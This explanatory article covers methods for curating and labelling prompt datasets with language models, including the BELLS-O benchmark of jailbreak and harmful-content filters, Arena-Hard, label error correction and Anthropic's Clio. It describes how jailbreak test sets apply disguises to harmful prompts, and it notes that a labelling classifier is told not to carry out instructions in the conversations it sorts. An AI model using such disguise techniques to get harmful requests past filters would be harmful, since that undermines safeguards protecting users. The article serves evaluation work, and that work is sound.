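In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems that screen prompts and responses for harmful content or jailbreaks. They are unusually open about how they chose their test prompts, and published the full instructions they gave to the curating model.

The main set contains 100 prompts for each of 11 categories of harm, such as privacy and self-harm, and 300 harmless prompts. In most harmful categories, the researchers wrote 30 prompts and took 40 from existing datasets. The other 30 came from a language model with few restrictions, which generated 60 candidates per category. A program removed exact duplicates, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the best 40, and the researchers picked the final 30 by hand. They used Haiku because more restrictive models tend to refuse to rank harmful prompts.

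The instructions divide the selection into four steps:

1. Judge each prompt's clarity, realism and distinctiveness, and whether it tests the category in a meaningful way. Reject prompts that are implausible, vague or trivial.
2. Group semantic duplicates, defined as prompts with the same core concept "despite different targets, tools, settings, or phrasing".
3. Sort the prompts into 10 to 12 themes, with about three or four in each.
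4. Keep only one prompt from each duplicate group, maximise variety across themes and return exactly the number requested.

The researchers set these rules and the numbers, but used the model to determine what was realistic, which ideas were the same, what the themes were and which member of each group to keep. The rules can also conflict. If the 60 candidates contain only 35 distinct and acceptable ideas, no selection of 40 can satisfy every rule.

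A program handled some of these failures. When Haiku kept several prompts that it had marked as duplicates, the program kept only the first one in the list. When Haiku selected too few prompts, the program added the highest-numbered prompts that Haiku had not chosen, which could include ones it had rejected. The researchers could then remove these by hand.

The definition of a duplicate is very broad, and the instructions add "Mark even subtle variations as duplicates." This helps to cover many ideas with few prompts, but some useful differences are likely to disappear:

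- **Different targets.** If ten prompts ask for the same abuse of ten ethnic groups, the rule keeps one. The test then can't show whether a filter protects some groups better than others.
- **Different wording.** A filter may catch a blunt request but miss the same request in slang or as a polite question. Keeping one version hides that weakness.
- **Vague or odd requests.** Real users often write unclear prompts, and some make implausible requests in earnest. Removing these makes the test tidier than the traffic that a filter has to screen.
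- **Common requests.** Limiting each theme to three or four prompts gives a rare kind of harm about as much weight as a common one.

The rule could not, however, merge a harmful request with a similar harmless one, such as the earlier questions about getting into a stranger's car and getting into your own, because Haiku did not filter the harmless prompts. Those came from an existing dataset or from the researchers.

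Two authors approved every prompt in the main set, including the human-written ones, and discussed any disagreements. They checked that each harmful prompt was clearly harmful, fitted its category and had a visible intent. They did not use independent raters or measure agreement between raters. More importantly for selection, they reviewed only the prompts that remained, so their approval cannot show what the filters lost. Waibl and colleagues saved Haiku's written reasoning but did not record how many prompts the filters rejected for each reason. They could learn more by running the screening systems on the 20 or so rejected candidates in each category and comparing the results with those for the selected prompts.

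Judging by detection rates, the model-generated prompts were slightly easier than the rest for 20 of 24 systems, with a median difference of 2.8 points. The gap was largest for the two Claude models, so Haiku may have favoured prompts that are easy for models in its own family.

A varied set of prompts can also be too small to support detailed conclusions. With 100 prompts per category, the researchers put the uncertainty in a category's detection rate at about 9 percentage points either way. The 30 generated prompts average about three per theme, too few to measure performance on any one theme. Waibl and colleagues ran the same prompts five times and found little variation between runs, so repeating them wouldn't help much. A system that raises no false alarms on the 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%, and only more harmless prompts could narrow that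 range.

In two of the benchmark's jailbreak datasets, the repetition is deliberate. The researchers built one by applying up to nine kinds of disguise to each of 620 harmful prompts from the main set. The other, BET, has 8,233 harmful prompts, all variations on ten requests.

Waibl and colleagues report the *design effect* of each dataset. Dividing a dataset's size by this number gives its effective sample size. The design effect is about 1.8 for the first dataset, so its 5,507 harmful prompts have an effective sample size of about 3,060. For BET it is about 53, so the effective sample size of its 8,233 prompts is only about 155. Each of BET's ten requests has about 823 variations, and with groups that large, a correlation of only 0.06 between results in the same group is enough to produce this design effect.

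GPT-5.2 detected 94.8% of BET's harmful prompts. Treating the prompts as unrelated would give a range of about 94.3% to 95.3%, but the researchers clustered them by underlying request, which gave a range of 90.1% to 99.6%. Even that range is rough because it rests on ten requests. The researchers gave no range for false alarms on BET's harmless prompts because those are all built around the same sentence. Among the five systems with the highest jailbreak detection rates, clustering made two of the ten pairwise differences statistically insignificant.

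Clustering does not reduce BET's influence on the average, so the researchers also gave each of the four jailbreak datasets equal weight in the overall detection rate. BET supplies 48% of the harmful prompts across these datasets but counts for a quarter of the rate.

### From BenchBuilder to live rankings

An earlier system, BenchBuilder, selected prompts from user traffic instead of generating them. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used it to reduce 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts to a 500-prompt benchmark called Arena-Hard-Auto, usually known as Arena-Hard.

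They first removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn and prompts that were not in English. Using embeddings, a program sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities it had:

- specificity
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

The researchers dropped prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5. More than 500 topics remained. The researchers chose 250 of these at random and took two prompts from each. Scoring the whole pool cost about $500.

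This favours long technical problems. A reasonable question such as "How many days are in a leap year?" needs little creativity or problem-solving, so it is unlikely to score 6. Topics made up of prompts like "hi" were also dropped. The remaining topics counted equally, however many users had asked about them, so Arena-Hard was not meant to estimate how well a model serves a typical user.

The selection method was meant to tell models apart, and there is good evidence that it worked. The researchers used it to choose 250 prompts from WildChat, another collection of chatbot conversations, and compared them with 250 random ones. Rankings from the selected prompts had a correlation of 91.5% with Chatbot Arena's human rankings, compared with 45.5% for the random prompts. There is less evidence that GPT-4-Turbo's individual scores were right. On a sample of 200 prompts, it agreed with the majority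 vote of three other language models 85.6% of the time, but the researchers didn't compare its scores with human ones.

SourcePulse's project summary, *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, lists 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts in the second version of Arena-Hard. The original selection may have neglected creative writing. Live rankings have largely replaced the 2024 set for evaluating current models. Arena was still adding models to its text, coding and agent rankings in late October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

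Arena also offers a ranking based on expert-level prompts, which it describes as a good way to differentiate between the leading models. Hard prompts get their own ranking and ordinary ones remain in the general ranking, so readers can see both. The disadvantage is that a new model has to collect human votes, whereas testing one on the original Arena-Hard cost about $20.

### Distance from the training data

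Test prompts should cover the subjects that a model was trained on without repeating the training prompts. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) measured how well their test prompts met both aims in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. Experts had written or approved about 2,800 example responses to teach a model to answer in line with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. The leaders of the three expert teams then wrote 150 new prompts to test it.

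The researchers embedded the test prompts and the 2,546 distinct training prompts. The embedding model gives almost any two texts a high cosine similarity, so they subtracted the average training embedding from every embedding and rescaled the results to the same length. After that, two random training prompts typically had a similarity of about 0, which made higher values easier to interpret.

The median similarity between each test prompt and its closest match among the training prompts was 0.45. The median between each training prompt and its closest match among the other training prompts was 0.50. The test prompts therefore covered familiar subjects, but were slightly less similar to the training prompts than the training prompts were to each other.

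This comparison is more informative than a similarity score alone, but repeats in the training data can distort it. One team's training prompts had a median similarity of 0.72 to their nearest neighbours because the team had asked the same questions in several ways. Its test prompts had a similarity of 0.48 to the training data, about the same as the other teams'. A reader who saw only that team's figures might wrongly conclude that its test prompts were unusually different from its training data.

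A median can also miss a few close copies, so the researchers checked by hand. No test prompt appeared word for word in the training data, but six of the 150 closely rephrased a training prompt. These six could not have changed the main result. In blind comparisons, assessors preferred the model trained on the experts' responses 51.3% of the time and the original model 14.4% of the time; the rest were ties or joint failures. Even if every judgment on the six prompts had favoured the new model, leaving them out would lower its share by only about two percentage points.

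The check did not cover the other 2.9 million or so examples in the training mix, but this matters little for the comparison because both models trained on them. Three assessors judged each pair of responses, producing 450 judgments for the 150 prompts. Sencar and colleagues used only the majority verdict on each prompt in the significance test, to avoid counting repeated judgments as independent evidence.

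## Sorting prompts into categories

A developer who wants a test to cover medicine, law and coding equally has to know which prompts belong to which subject. Google practitioners wanted a language model to help decide which of ten categories fit a prompt. A language model can apply a *taxonomy*, a fixed list of categories with a definition for each, well to most prompts and still badly miscount the prompts in rare categories.

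### Writing the taxonomy

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes WebOrganizer, a system that sorts pre-training web pages by topic and format. Sorting prompts is much the same task, and the paper gives the system's definitions and instructions in full.

The researchers started from existing lists, including a volunteer-run web directory and Google's advertising categories. They drafted broad categories and had the large open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B sort a sample of pages into them. They then read the results and revised the definitions. After repeated rounds, they had 24 topics, such as health, politics and travel, and 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial and product page.

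Many of the definitions deal with borderline cases. Nutritional science belongs to health, but health insurance belongs to finance and business. An educational page about food goes under food, not education. A "top ten" article is a "listicle", but a list that helps visitors navigate a site is a "content listing".

Wettig and colleagues put mathematics under science and technology because they wanted every category to be reasonably common. They also merged comment sections with discussion forums because models had trouble telling them apart. Merging categories that a model confuses raises its measured accuracy without making it better at distinguishing the texts. This does little harm with web forums, but a safety team could not merge questions about treating a poisoning with questions about poisoning someone just because a model confused them.

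### Applying it

For each page, the model receives the web address, up to 50,000 characters of text, the 24 category definitions, and five worked examples, each a borderline page with an explanation of the right choice. Each category has a letter from A to X, and the model must begin its answer with one of these letters.

Fixed answers are easy to count. They also let a program read the probability that the model assigned to each option's letter, so a page about diets might get 60% for health and 40% for food instead of just "health". The program shuffles the categories and examples for every page because models can favour an option for its position in a list. The order still matters slightly. Among pages on which Llama was at least 75% confident, it chose the same topic for 98% and the same format for 97% when the shuffle changed.

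WebOrganizer gives each page only its most prominent topic, so the topic shares add up to 100%, but a single label suits some material badly. Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, studied 119,561 prompts from eight datasets for testing and improving the safety of image generators. GPT-4o mini gave each prompt one of 18 labels, and the researchers checked 1,316 of these by hand. They judged 96% of the sexual content labels correct, but only 39% of the fundamental rights labels. Prompts in the rarer categories often fitted several at once, and the researchers recommend that future methods allow multiple labels.

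Allowing several labels gives the model more chances to add a false one, though, because it answers 18 yes-or-no questions about each prompt instead of one multiple-choice question. If each of the 17 wrong categories has a 3% chance of a mistaken yes, the model adds about one false label for every two prompts.

A taxonomy also needs a place for prompts that fit none of its categories. Bavalatti and colleagues added two categories, "benign" and "harmful other", to a published list of 16 risks. The "harmful other" category received 6.56% of the prompts, or about 7,800, but only about half of the labels checked in that category were right. Someone should read a sample of the prompts in any such category. Many similar prompts suggest that the taxonomy is missing a category, while prompts that plainly belong elsewhere suggest that the definitions are unclear.

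The researchers checked by hand whether the model's labels were correct. This measured precision, but not how many prompts of each kind had ended up under other labels. GPT-4o mini labeled about 30,600 prompts as benign, and 89% of the benign labels checked were right, so perhaps 3,400 of these prompts were harmful. The manipulation category contained only 91 prompts, so if even a few percent of the 3,400 were about manipulation, its true size would be double. The paper's finding that these datasets concentrate on sexual content is reliable, since that label covers about 49% of the prompts and is usually right, but the sizes of the small categories are very uncertain.

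### Prompts on the border

With a single list of categories, the model has to choose one even when a prompt fits two. "In my novel, a nurse gives a toddler too much ibuprofen. What would the parents notice?" could count as medicine or creative writing, and "Write a program that predicts where an artillery shell will land" could count as coding or weapons.

One solution is to ask separate questions about each prompt. WebOrganizer does this with topic and format, and its instructions explain that a book excerpt about a first date belongs to social life, not literature. For chatbot prompts, a developer might ask about the task, the subject and the need for a safety check:

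| Prompt | Task | Subject | Safety check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse in the novel | Question, for use in fiction | Medicine | Yes |
| The artillery program | Coding | Weapons | Yes |
| "Write a sonnet about my grandmother's cancer" | Creative writing | Family, illness | No |
| "Can I record my doctor's appointment?" | Question | Law | No |

The developer still has to decide how much medical content a prompt needs to count as medical. A developer testing medical accuracy can count a prompt if a good answer depends on medical knowledge, which includes the question about the nurse but not the sonnet. A team that removes private health information from its data needs nearly the opposite rule, because the sonnet reveals a real person's illness and the novel doesn't.

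People also find some of these questions harder than others. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, had two authors independently categorise 129 datasets of prompts. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two authors labelled whole datasets, with documentation to help them. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement), was 0.857 on a dataset's subject but 0.606 on its "cognitive intent", such as retrieving information or reasoning logically. Intent is probably even harder to agree on for a single prompt.

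A random sample of prompts is a poor test of category boundaries because most of the prompts will be easy to categorize. A better test is to write a few dozen borderline prompts, have experts label them under the written rules, and compare the model's labels with theirs. If the experts disagree with each other, the category definition needs work before the model's labels can be judged.

### Training a small classifier

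A model with 405 billion parameters is too expensive to run on a whole pre-training collection. Developers instead use its labels to train a much smaller model that imitates it, a process called *distillation*. WebOrganizer's small models have 140 million parameters, and Wettig and colleagues trained one for topics and one for formats in the same way:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a cheap model, labelled 1 million pages, and the researchers trained the small model on most of them.
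2. Llama 3.1 405B labelled 100,000 of those pages. The researchers continued the training on 80,000 and kept 20,000 for choosing settings and testing.
3. The small model labelled the whole collection of 200 billion tokens.

The small model learned to match Llama's probabilities for all 24 categories, not just the most likely one. Its training data therefore distinguished pages that clearly fit one category from pages that could fit several.

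The finished topic classifier agreed with Llama 405B on 93.5% of pages, and the format classifier on 91.8%. In the worst categories, agreement was 87.1% for topic and 80.5% for format. The first stage helped most with difficult categories. Without it, agreement in the worst format category fell from 80.5% to 74.1%.

These figures cover only pages on which Llama was at least 75% confident, which excludes the hardest 14% of pages for topic and 21% for format. They also measure agreement with Llama rather than with people. If Llama labeled 90% of pages correctly and the small model matched 93.5% of those labels, the small model would label about 84% of pages correctly, plus any on which it happened to correct Llama's mistakes.

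Labels like these can still improve training. Wettig and colleagues used small trial models to predict which mixture of categories would help most on two benchmarks, MMLU and the common-sense test HellaSwag. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. The model trained on the original mixture averaged 51.6% on nine tests. Adjusting the topics raised the average to 53.7%, adjusting the formats raised it to 53.4%, and adjusting both raised it to 54.6%. Adjusting groups that a program found in the embeddings, without written definitions, gave 53.2%, so the taxonomy's main advantage was that topic and format could be combined.

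The labels also helped to explain an existing filter. FineWeb-Edu, which selects pages that a classifier rates as educational, raised the average score to 54.2%. Copying the proportions of topics and formats in its selection, but choosing pages at random within each category, produced 84% of the gain. Much of the filter's apparent selection for quality was selection for subjects such as science, whose share it had raised from 4.1% to 15.8%. For another quality filter, the same method produced only 35% of the gain.

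The same approach works for ratings. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) present a family of small open models for Portuguese in *Tucano 2 Cool*. They used language models to judge the quality of the pre-training data, with separate instructions for educational value and toxicity, and trained a classifier for each rating. Such a classifier learns to apply labels such as "toxic" the way its judge does, so an error in the judge's instructions can affect the entire collection.

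### Why rare categories go wrong

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 prompts, or 2%, are medical. A curating model correctly labels 90% of them as medical (its *sensitivity*, or recall) and correctly leaves the label off 97% of the other prompts (its *specificity*). The model therefore labels 180 medical prompts and 294 others as medical. That makes 474 prompts, or 4.7% of the total, and only 38% of them are medical.

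The model's overall accuracy is 96.9%, lower than the 98% that a program would get by never using the label "medical".

As with duplicates, the same error rates do more damage when the category is rare:

| True share | Reported share | Share of labelled prompts that belong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 13% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 77% |
| 30% | 29.1% | 93% |

Errors like these can badly distort the score for one category. Suppose a chatbot answers 60% of medical prompts well and 90% of other prompts well. Its score on the prompts labelled medical will be about 79%, because most of those prompts aren't actually medical. If a new version answers 80% of medical prompts well, a gain of 20 points, the "medical" score rises by less than 8 points.

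The simplest remedy is to have people read the 474 labelled prompts and discard the 294 that don't belong, which is far less work than reading all 10,000. This doesn't recover the 20 medical prompts that the model missed, which may be unusual, such as questions in slang or inside a story. If chatbots also do worse on those, the score on the cleaned set will be slightly too high.

### Correcting the totals

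A developer who only needs to know how common a category is can correct the total without finding the individual errors. The reported share consists of medical prompts that the model recognised and other prompts that it mislabelled:

reported share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

The *false-positive rate* is 1 minus the specificity, or 3% here. Solving for the true share gives:

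true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02, the correct 2%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct disease surveys for the errors of a medical test.

The formula needs accurate error rates, especially for rare categories. If the developer assumed a false-positive rate of 2%, the estimate would be 3.1%. At 4% it would be 0.9%, and at 5% it would be negative. To measure a false-positive rate of 3% to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 1,100 non-medical prompts. The error rates must also come from similar data, since a model that rarely mislabels coding questions may often mislabel questions about exercise.

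Correcting every category for misclassified prompts requires an error rate for each way one category can be mistaken for another. With 24 categories, there are 552 such rates (24 × 23), and people would have to label enough prompts in each category to estimate its 23 rates. For most developers, it is more practical to correct only the few categories that matter.

Comparing two groups of prompts is easier if the error rates are the same in both:

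reported difference = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true difference

In the example the multiplier is 0.87, so the model makes every difference look slightly smaller than it is. But if the error rates vary between groups, the model can create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose that 2% of prompts are medical on both a cooking app and a fitness app. The false-positive rate is 3% for the cooking prompts but 5% for the fitness prompts, which often mention muscles and injuries. The model then labels 4.7% of the cooking prompts and 6.7% of the fitness prompts as medical. Labelling more prompts would only make the false difference look more certain.

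### Sorting ChatGPT messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own users, is the best-known use of these methods. It classified a representative sample of conversations from the consumer product. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing were the three most common topics, together making up nearly 80% of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%.

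*How People Use ChatGPT* used five classifiers, each a language model with its own written instructions. The most detailed one sorted messages into 333 work activities. Another labelled each message 1 if it was related to work and 0 if it wasn't. Its instructions included an example of each ("rewrite this HR complaint" and "does ice reduce pimples?") and a rule against carrying out any instructions in the conversation. Any developer who sorts prompts with a language model needs a similar rule, or the model may answer a prompt instead of labelling it.

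To protect privacy, no researcher read any of the ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*. The team instead checked its classifiers against human labels for public conversations from WildChat. A critique on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that this check covered only 149 conversations. That may be enough to catch a bad yes-or-no classifier, but there are 333 work activities, more than twice the number of conversations checked.

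The human labels were also too inconsistent to show that any classifier is accurate. The critique reports that agreement between people had a kappa of 0.46 for the topic of a conversation and 0.13 for the quality of the interaction. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, two people would agree 73% of the time at a kappa of 0.46 and less than 57% of the time at 0.13, compared with 50% by chance.

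Thoughtful Technologist also tried the work classifier on an invented conversation that was entirely about work but ended with a casual message. The classifier returned 0 (not work). The critique argues that such errors might explain the apparent growth in non-work use, but that seems unlikely. Suppose the classifier was right about 90% of work messages and 90% of other messages throughout. Reported work shares of 47% and 27% would then mean true shares of about 46% and 21%, a larger shift than the one reported. For errors to produce the whole trend while people's habits stayed the same, the proportion of work messages the classifier correctly identified would have had to fall from 90% to 47%. The growth in non-work use is therefore much better supported than the exact share of any one topic.

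### When the labelling model changes the conclusion

Two developers who label the same prompts with different models can reach different conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion in social science, where researchers often use these labels to compare groups of texts.

The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets with human labels, such as judging whether sentences in British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts, each with at least five versions of the instructions, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with every set of model labels.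 They counted a conclusion from the model labels as wrong if a statistically significant difference appeared only with the model labels, appeared only with the human labels, or appeared with both but in opposite directions.

GPT-4o had the lowest overall error rate, 31%, with equal weight given to cases where the human labels showed a difference and cases where they showed none. When the human labels showed no difference, GPT-4o's labels produced a false one 26.3% of the time. When the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time. The smallest models were wrong about 50% of the time, only slightly better than the 53% error rate of random labels.

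High accuracy did little to prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels had an F1 score of 93% but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. A few errors can be enough to cause this if most of them fall in one group, as in the example of the two apps.

By choosing among models and instructions, a researcher could nearly always get the answer they wanted. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. These percentages partly reflect the number of attempts. Eighteen models and five sets of instructions make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. Still, a developer who tries several labelling models and reports only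 one can unintentionally mislead readers in the same way.

The 31% figure counts some conclusions as wrong even when the human and model labels give almost the same result, such as p-values of 0.04 and 0.06. Error rates peaked at around 70% near the 0.05 threshold but remained substantial far from it. The human labels are also only a sample, so they can miss a real difference. Newer models have since overtaken all 18 that the study used. Larger models did better within nearly every family, so current ones probably make fewer of these errors, though the gains from size were already shrinking. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's error rate by only five points.

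Baumann and colleagues also report that the choice of instructions explained less than 1% of the predictable variation in errors. Wording may still matter, because the analysis considered only how detailed the instructions were and whether they included examples, not their exact phrasing, and all its factors together explained just 15% of the variation.

### Combining model labels with human ones

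*Prediction-powered inference* is a way to correct a large set of model labels with a small set of human ones. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of 1 million prompts are medical:

1. The curating model labels all of them and reports 4.74%.
2. People label a random sample of 2,000 and find 40 medical prompts.
3. The model had labelled 95 prompts in the same sample as medical. Its count is therefore too high by 55 in 2,000, or 2.75 percentage points.
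4. Subtracting this from 4.74% gives an estimate of 1.99%.

The developer doesn't need to know the model's sensitivity or specificity to use the method. The method has no systematic error, however bad the model is, as long as humans label a random sample correctly.

However, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. The 2,000 human labels alone would give an estimate of 2.0% with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Adding the million model labels and correcting for their errors raises the standard error to 0.39 points. The model makes so many false positives in this rare category that correcting for them adds more uncertainty than its labels remove.

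A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the model's labels only partial weight. It multiplies them by a number λ (lambda), usually between 0 and 1, both in the full set and in the sample:

estimate = human share in sample + λ × (model's share in full set − model's share in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 ignores the model's labels. The best value here is about 0.38, which lowers the standard error to 0.26 points. About 3,000 human labels alone would be as precise, so adding the million model labels helps as much as adding about 1,000 human ones. For a category that makes up 30% of prompts, with the same error rates, combining 2,000 human labels with the model's labels would be as precise as using about 8,700 human labels alone.

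Baumann and colleagues tested *design-based supervised learning* and *confidence-driven inference*, two methods that use the same idea. The second also has people label more of the texts the model is likely to get wrong, then adjusts for the uneven sampling. Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave false differences in 30% to 38% of cases. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected methods missed real differences much more often, by as much as 60 percentage points in some cases.

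With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone worked best on average. The overall error rate was about 20%, lower than for any combination of human and model labels. This result may not apply to very large collections, because the researchers capped their datasets at about 10,000 texts. The 1,000 labels therefore covered at least a tenth of the texts and sometimes more than half. The advantage of human labels also depends on the model. The tuned method gains most when a model's labels closely track human ones, and a better model than those in the study would produce more useful labels.

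All these methods need human labels from the data the developer wants to describe. OpenAI could not have used its WildChat labels to correct its ChatGPT totals this way, because WildChat users and ChatGPT users may write different kinds of messages. A company that promises not to read its users' messages could instead ask a random sample of users to label their own, although those who agree may not be typical.

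## Summarising what a dataset contains

A developer who has just received a dataset may not know which categories to sort its prompts into. The obvious first step is to ask a language model what the dataset contains. Models write convincing answers, but most ways of asking don't make them count anything, so the topics in a summary are usually more reliable than words such as "most" and "rarely".

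### Description, shares and differences

A developer could ask three different things about a set of chatbot prompts:

- **What is in it?** An answer might be "coding, travel and medical questions".
- **How common is each topic?** An answer needs numbers, such as 40% coding, 10% travel and 5% medical.
- **How does it differ from last year's set?** An answer might be that medical questions rose from 2% to 5%.

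A few examples of each topic are enough to check a description, but checking a share or a difference requires counting. One question from the Google study, "Which topics are extremely prevalent in this dataset?", is about shares, but a model can answer it with only a description.

Comparing two summaries is a poor way to compare two datasets. If a topic makes up 0.1% of prompts in one set and 1% in a later one, that could be the most important difference between them, but a summary of either set would probably leave it out. A topic can also appear in only one of the summaries even when it is equally common in both sets.

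Even a plain description of a dataset depends on what the reader cares about. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare many outputs from one model, found that participants had no shared definition of "the distribution" of a set of texts. One participant noticed that a model's stories about a boy and his pet might have many different plots but were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. An instruction that names what to describe, such as "List the subjects that users ask about", is therefore better than "summarise this dataset".

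### Putting everything in one query

The simplest procedure is to paste all the items into one prompt and ask for a summary. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit for GPT-5.6 Sol as 1.05 million tokens, enough for about 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each. The developer has to sample from a larger dataset.

A sample can miss a topic completely. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 prompts, or 0.5%, are about eating disorders. Each prompt drawn at random has a 99.5% chance of being about something else, so the chance that a sample of 200 contains none of them is

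0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

About 37% of samples contain no prompts about eating disorders, so a summary of one of these samples can't mention the topic, however good the model is. Another 37% contain exactly one such prompt, which a summary of the main themes could reasonably omit. Only 26% contain two or more.

If a topic makes up 0.5% of a dataset, the developer needs to sample about 600 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one on that topic. Dividing 3 by the topic's share gives this estimate (3 / 0.005 = 600). A 95% chance of including at least five requires about 1,830 prompts.

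With a bigger sample, the model may overlook items or describe one vivid prompt as a trend. It may also give percentages without having counted, since "about 15% of prompts" is as easy to write as "some prompts".

Long inputs also cost more. Belcak and colleagues found that generating text cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one, depending on the model. Across a broad range of tasks, models lost little or no accuracy when a program kept their inputs short. None of the tasks involved summarising a dataset, but the result is a reason for developers to try splitting the data into smaller pieces.

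### Summarising batches and merging the summaries

To cover a dataset that is too large for one query, a developer can work in batches:

1. A program shuffles the items and splits them up, for example into 500 batches of 200.
2. A model summarises each batch.
3. A model merges the summaries, in several rounds if there are too many for one query.

The model now receives every item, but the final summary can still omit a topic. Each batch contains one prompt about eating disorders on average. If each summary lists ten main themes, the topic might not appear in any of the 500 summaries, and the merging model cannot recover it. Without the shuffle, a small topic can also get too much prominence. If 100 prompts about beekeeping are next to each other in the file, they become a main theme of one batch and may end up in the final summary, although they are only 0.1% of the data.

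Merging summaries also loses information about how common each topic is. Coding makes up 40% of the prompts and travel 10%, but both could appear in all 500 summaries. From 500 mentions of each, a model couldn't infer that coding is four times as common.

Counts don't have this problem, because a program can add them. If one batch has 78 coding prompts and the next has 83, together they have 161. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) uses a similar idea, keeping fixed-size statistics for long streams of records and merging those instead of text. The batches must share one list of categories, though, because the total means little if the model counts "health" in one batch and "medicine and fitness" in another.

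*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) divides a long document among agents that each handle at most 8,000 tokens. On a counting test, errors in labelling the pieces and in merging the results compounded as the documents grew longer.

### Clustering first, then naming

In the third procedure, a program forms the clusters and a language model only describes them. The program computes an embedding of each item and then usually runs *k-means*. This method starts with *k* points, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its items, and repeats until the clusters barely change. The model then reads a sample of items from each cluster and names the cluster.

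The main advantage over the other procedures is that the size of each cluster is a real count. The program counts all the items that lie close together, but the model names the cluster based only on the items it read. If the name doesn't fit the rest, the count is correct for the cluster but wrong for the named topic.

The choice of *k* determines which topics are visible. With 1,000 clusters of about 100 prompts each, the 500 prompts about eating disorders could fill several clusters. With 20 clusters of about 5,000, they would probably be part of a broader cluster such as "health and fitness advice". K-means also assigns every item to a cluster, even items that resemble no others.

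The best-documented example is Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first writes a short answer to a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Clio then embeds and clusters these answers rather than the conversations themselves, so the analyst can choose what the clusters are about. For example, asking about users' prompting style would group the same conversations by style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, of which $45 was for the short answers.

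Clio can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. For example, it exposed a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines, which would have been hard to see in any single conversation.

### How well Clio was tested

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand and found that 96% of 200 conversation summaries were accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests. In the average cluster, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong.

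The researchers also tested the whole Clio system on conversations with known topics. They wrote 20 broad categories, and Claude generated narrower topics within each, then 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of the conversations to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set covering 18 harmful or unethical subjects, it matched 84% correctly.

The 94% is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations, but weaker evidence that it can discover topics. Clio formed its own small clusters, but the researchers then gave it the 20 correct categories to assign them to. A developer with an unfamiliar dataset has no such list. When Clio also generated the broad categories, the researchers judged the results only by inspection. Most looked sensible, but Clio put a significant fraction of the geopolitics questions under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot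 technology issues", a name that doesn't indicate that the data included geopolitics.

The test also provides little evidence about rare topics. The 20 categories averaged 5% of the conversations, ten times the share of the eating disorder prompts in the example. In normal use, Clio deletes small clusters to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of "small". With that limit, a topic with 40 conversations would be deleted even if the clustering had separated it perfectly. The rule makes sense for users' private chats, but a developer searching a test set for rare and dangerous requests should switch it off.

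A topic's measured share also depends on whether the developer samples conversations or replies. Tamkin and colleagues drew conversations at random for some analyses. For others, they drew Claude's replies at random and kept the conversations containing them, which favours long conversations. Suppose half of all conversations are about coding, and these average 20 replies while the others average 5. Coding would make up 50% of a sample drawn by conversation but about 80% of one drawn by reply.

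### Can models count what they read?

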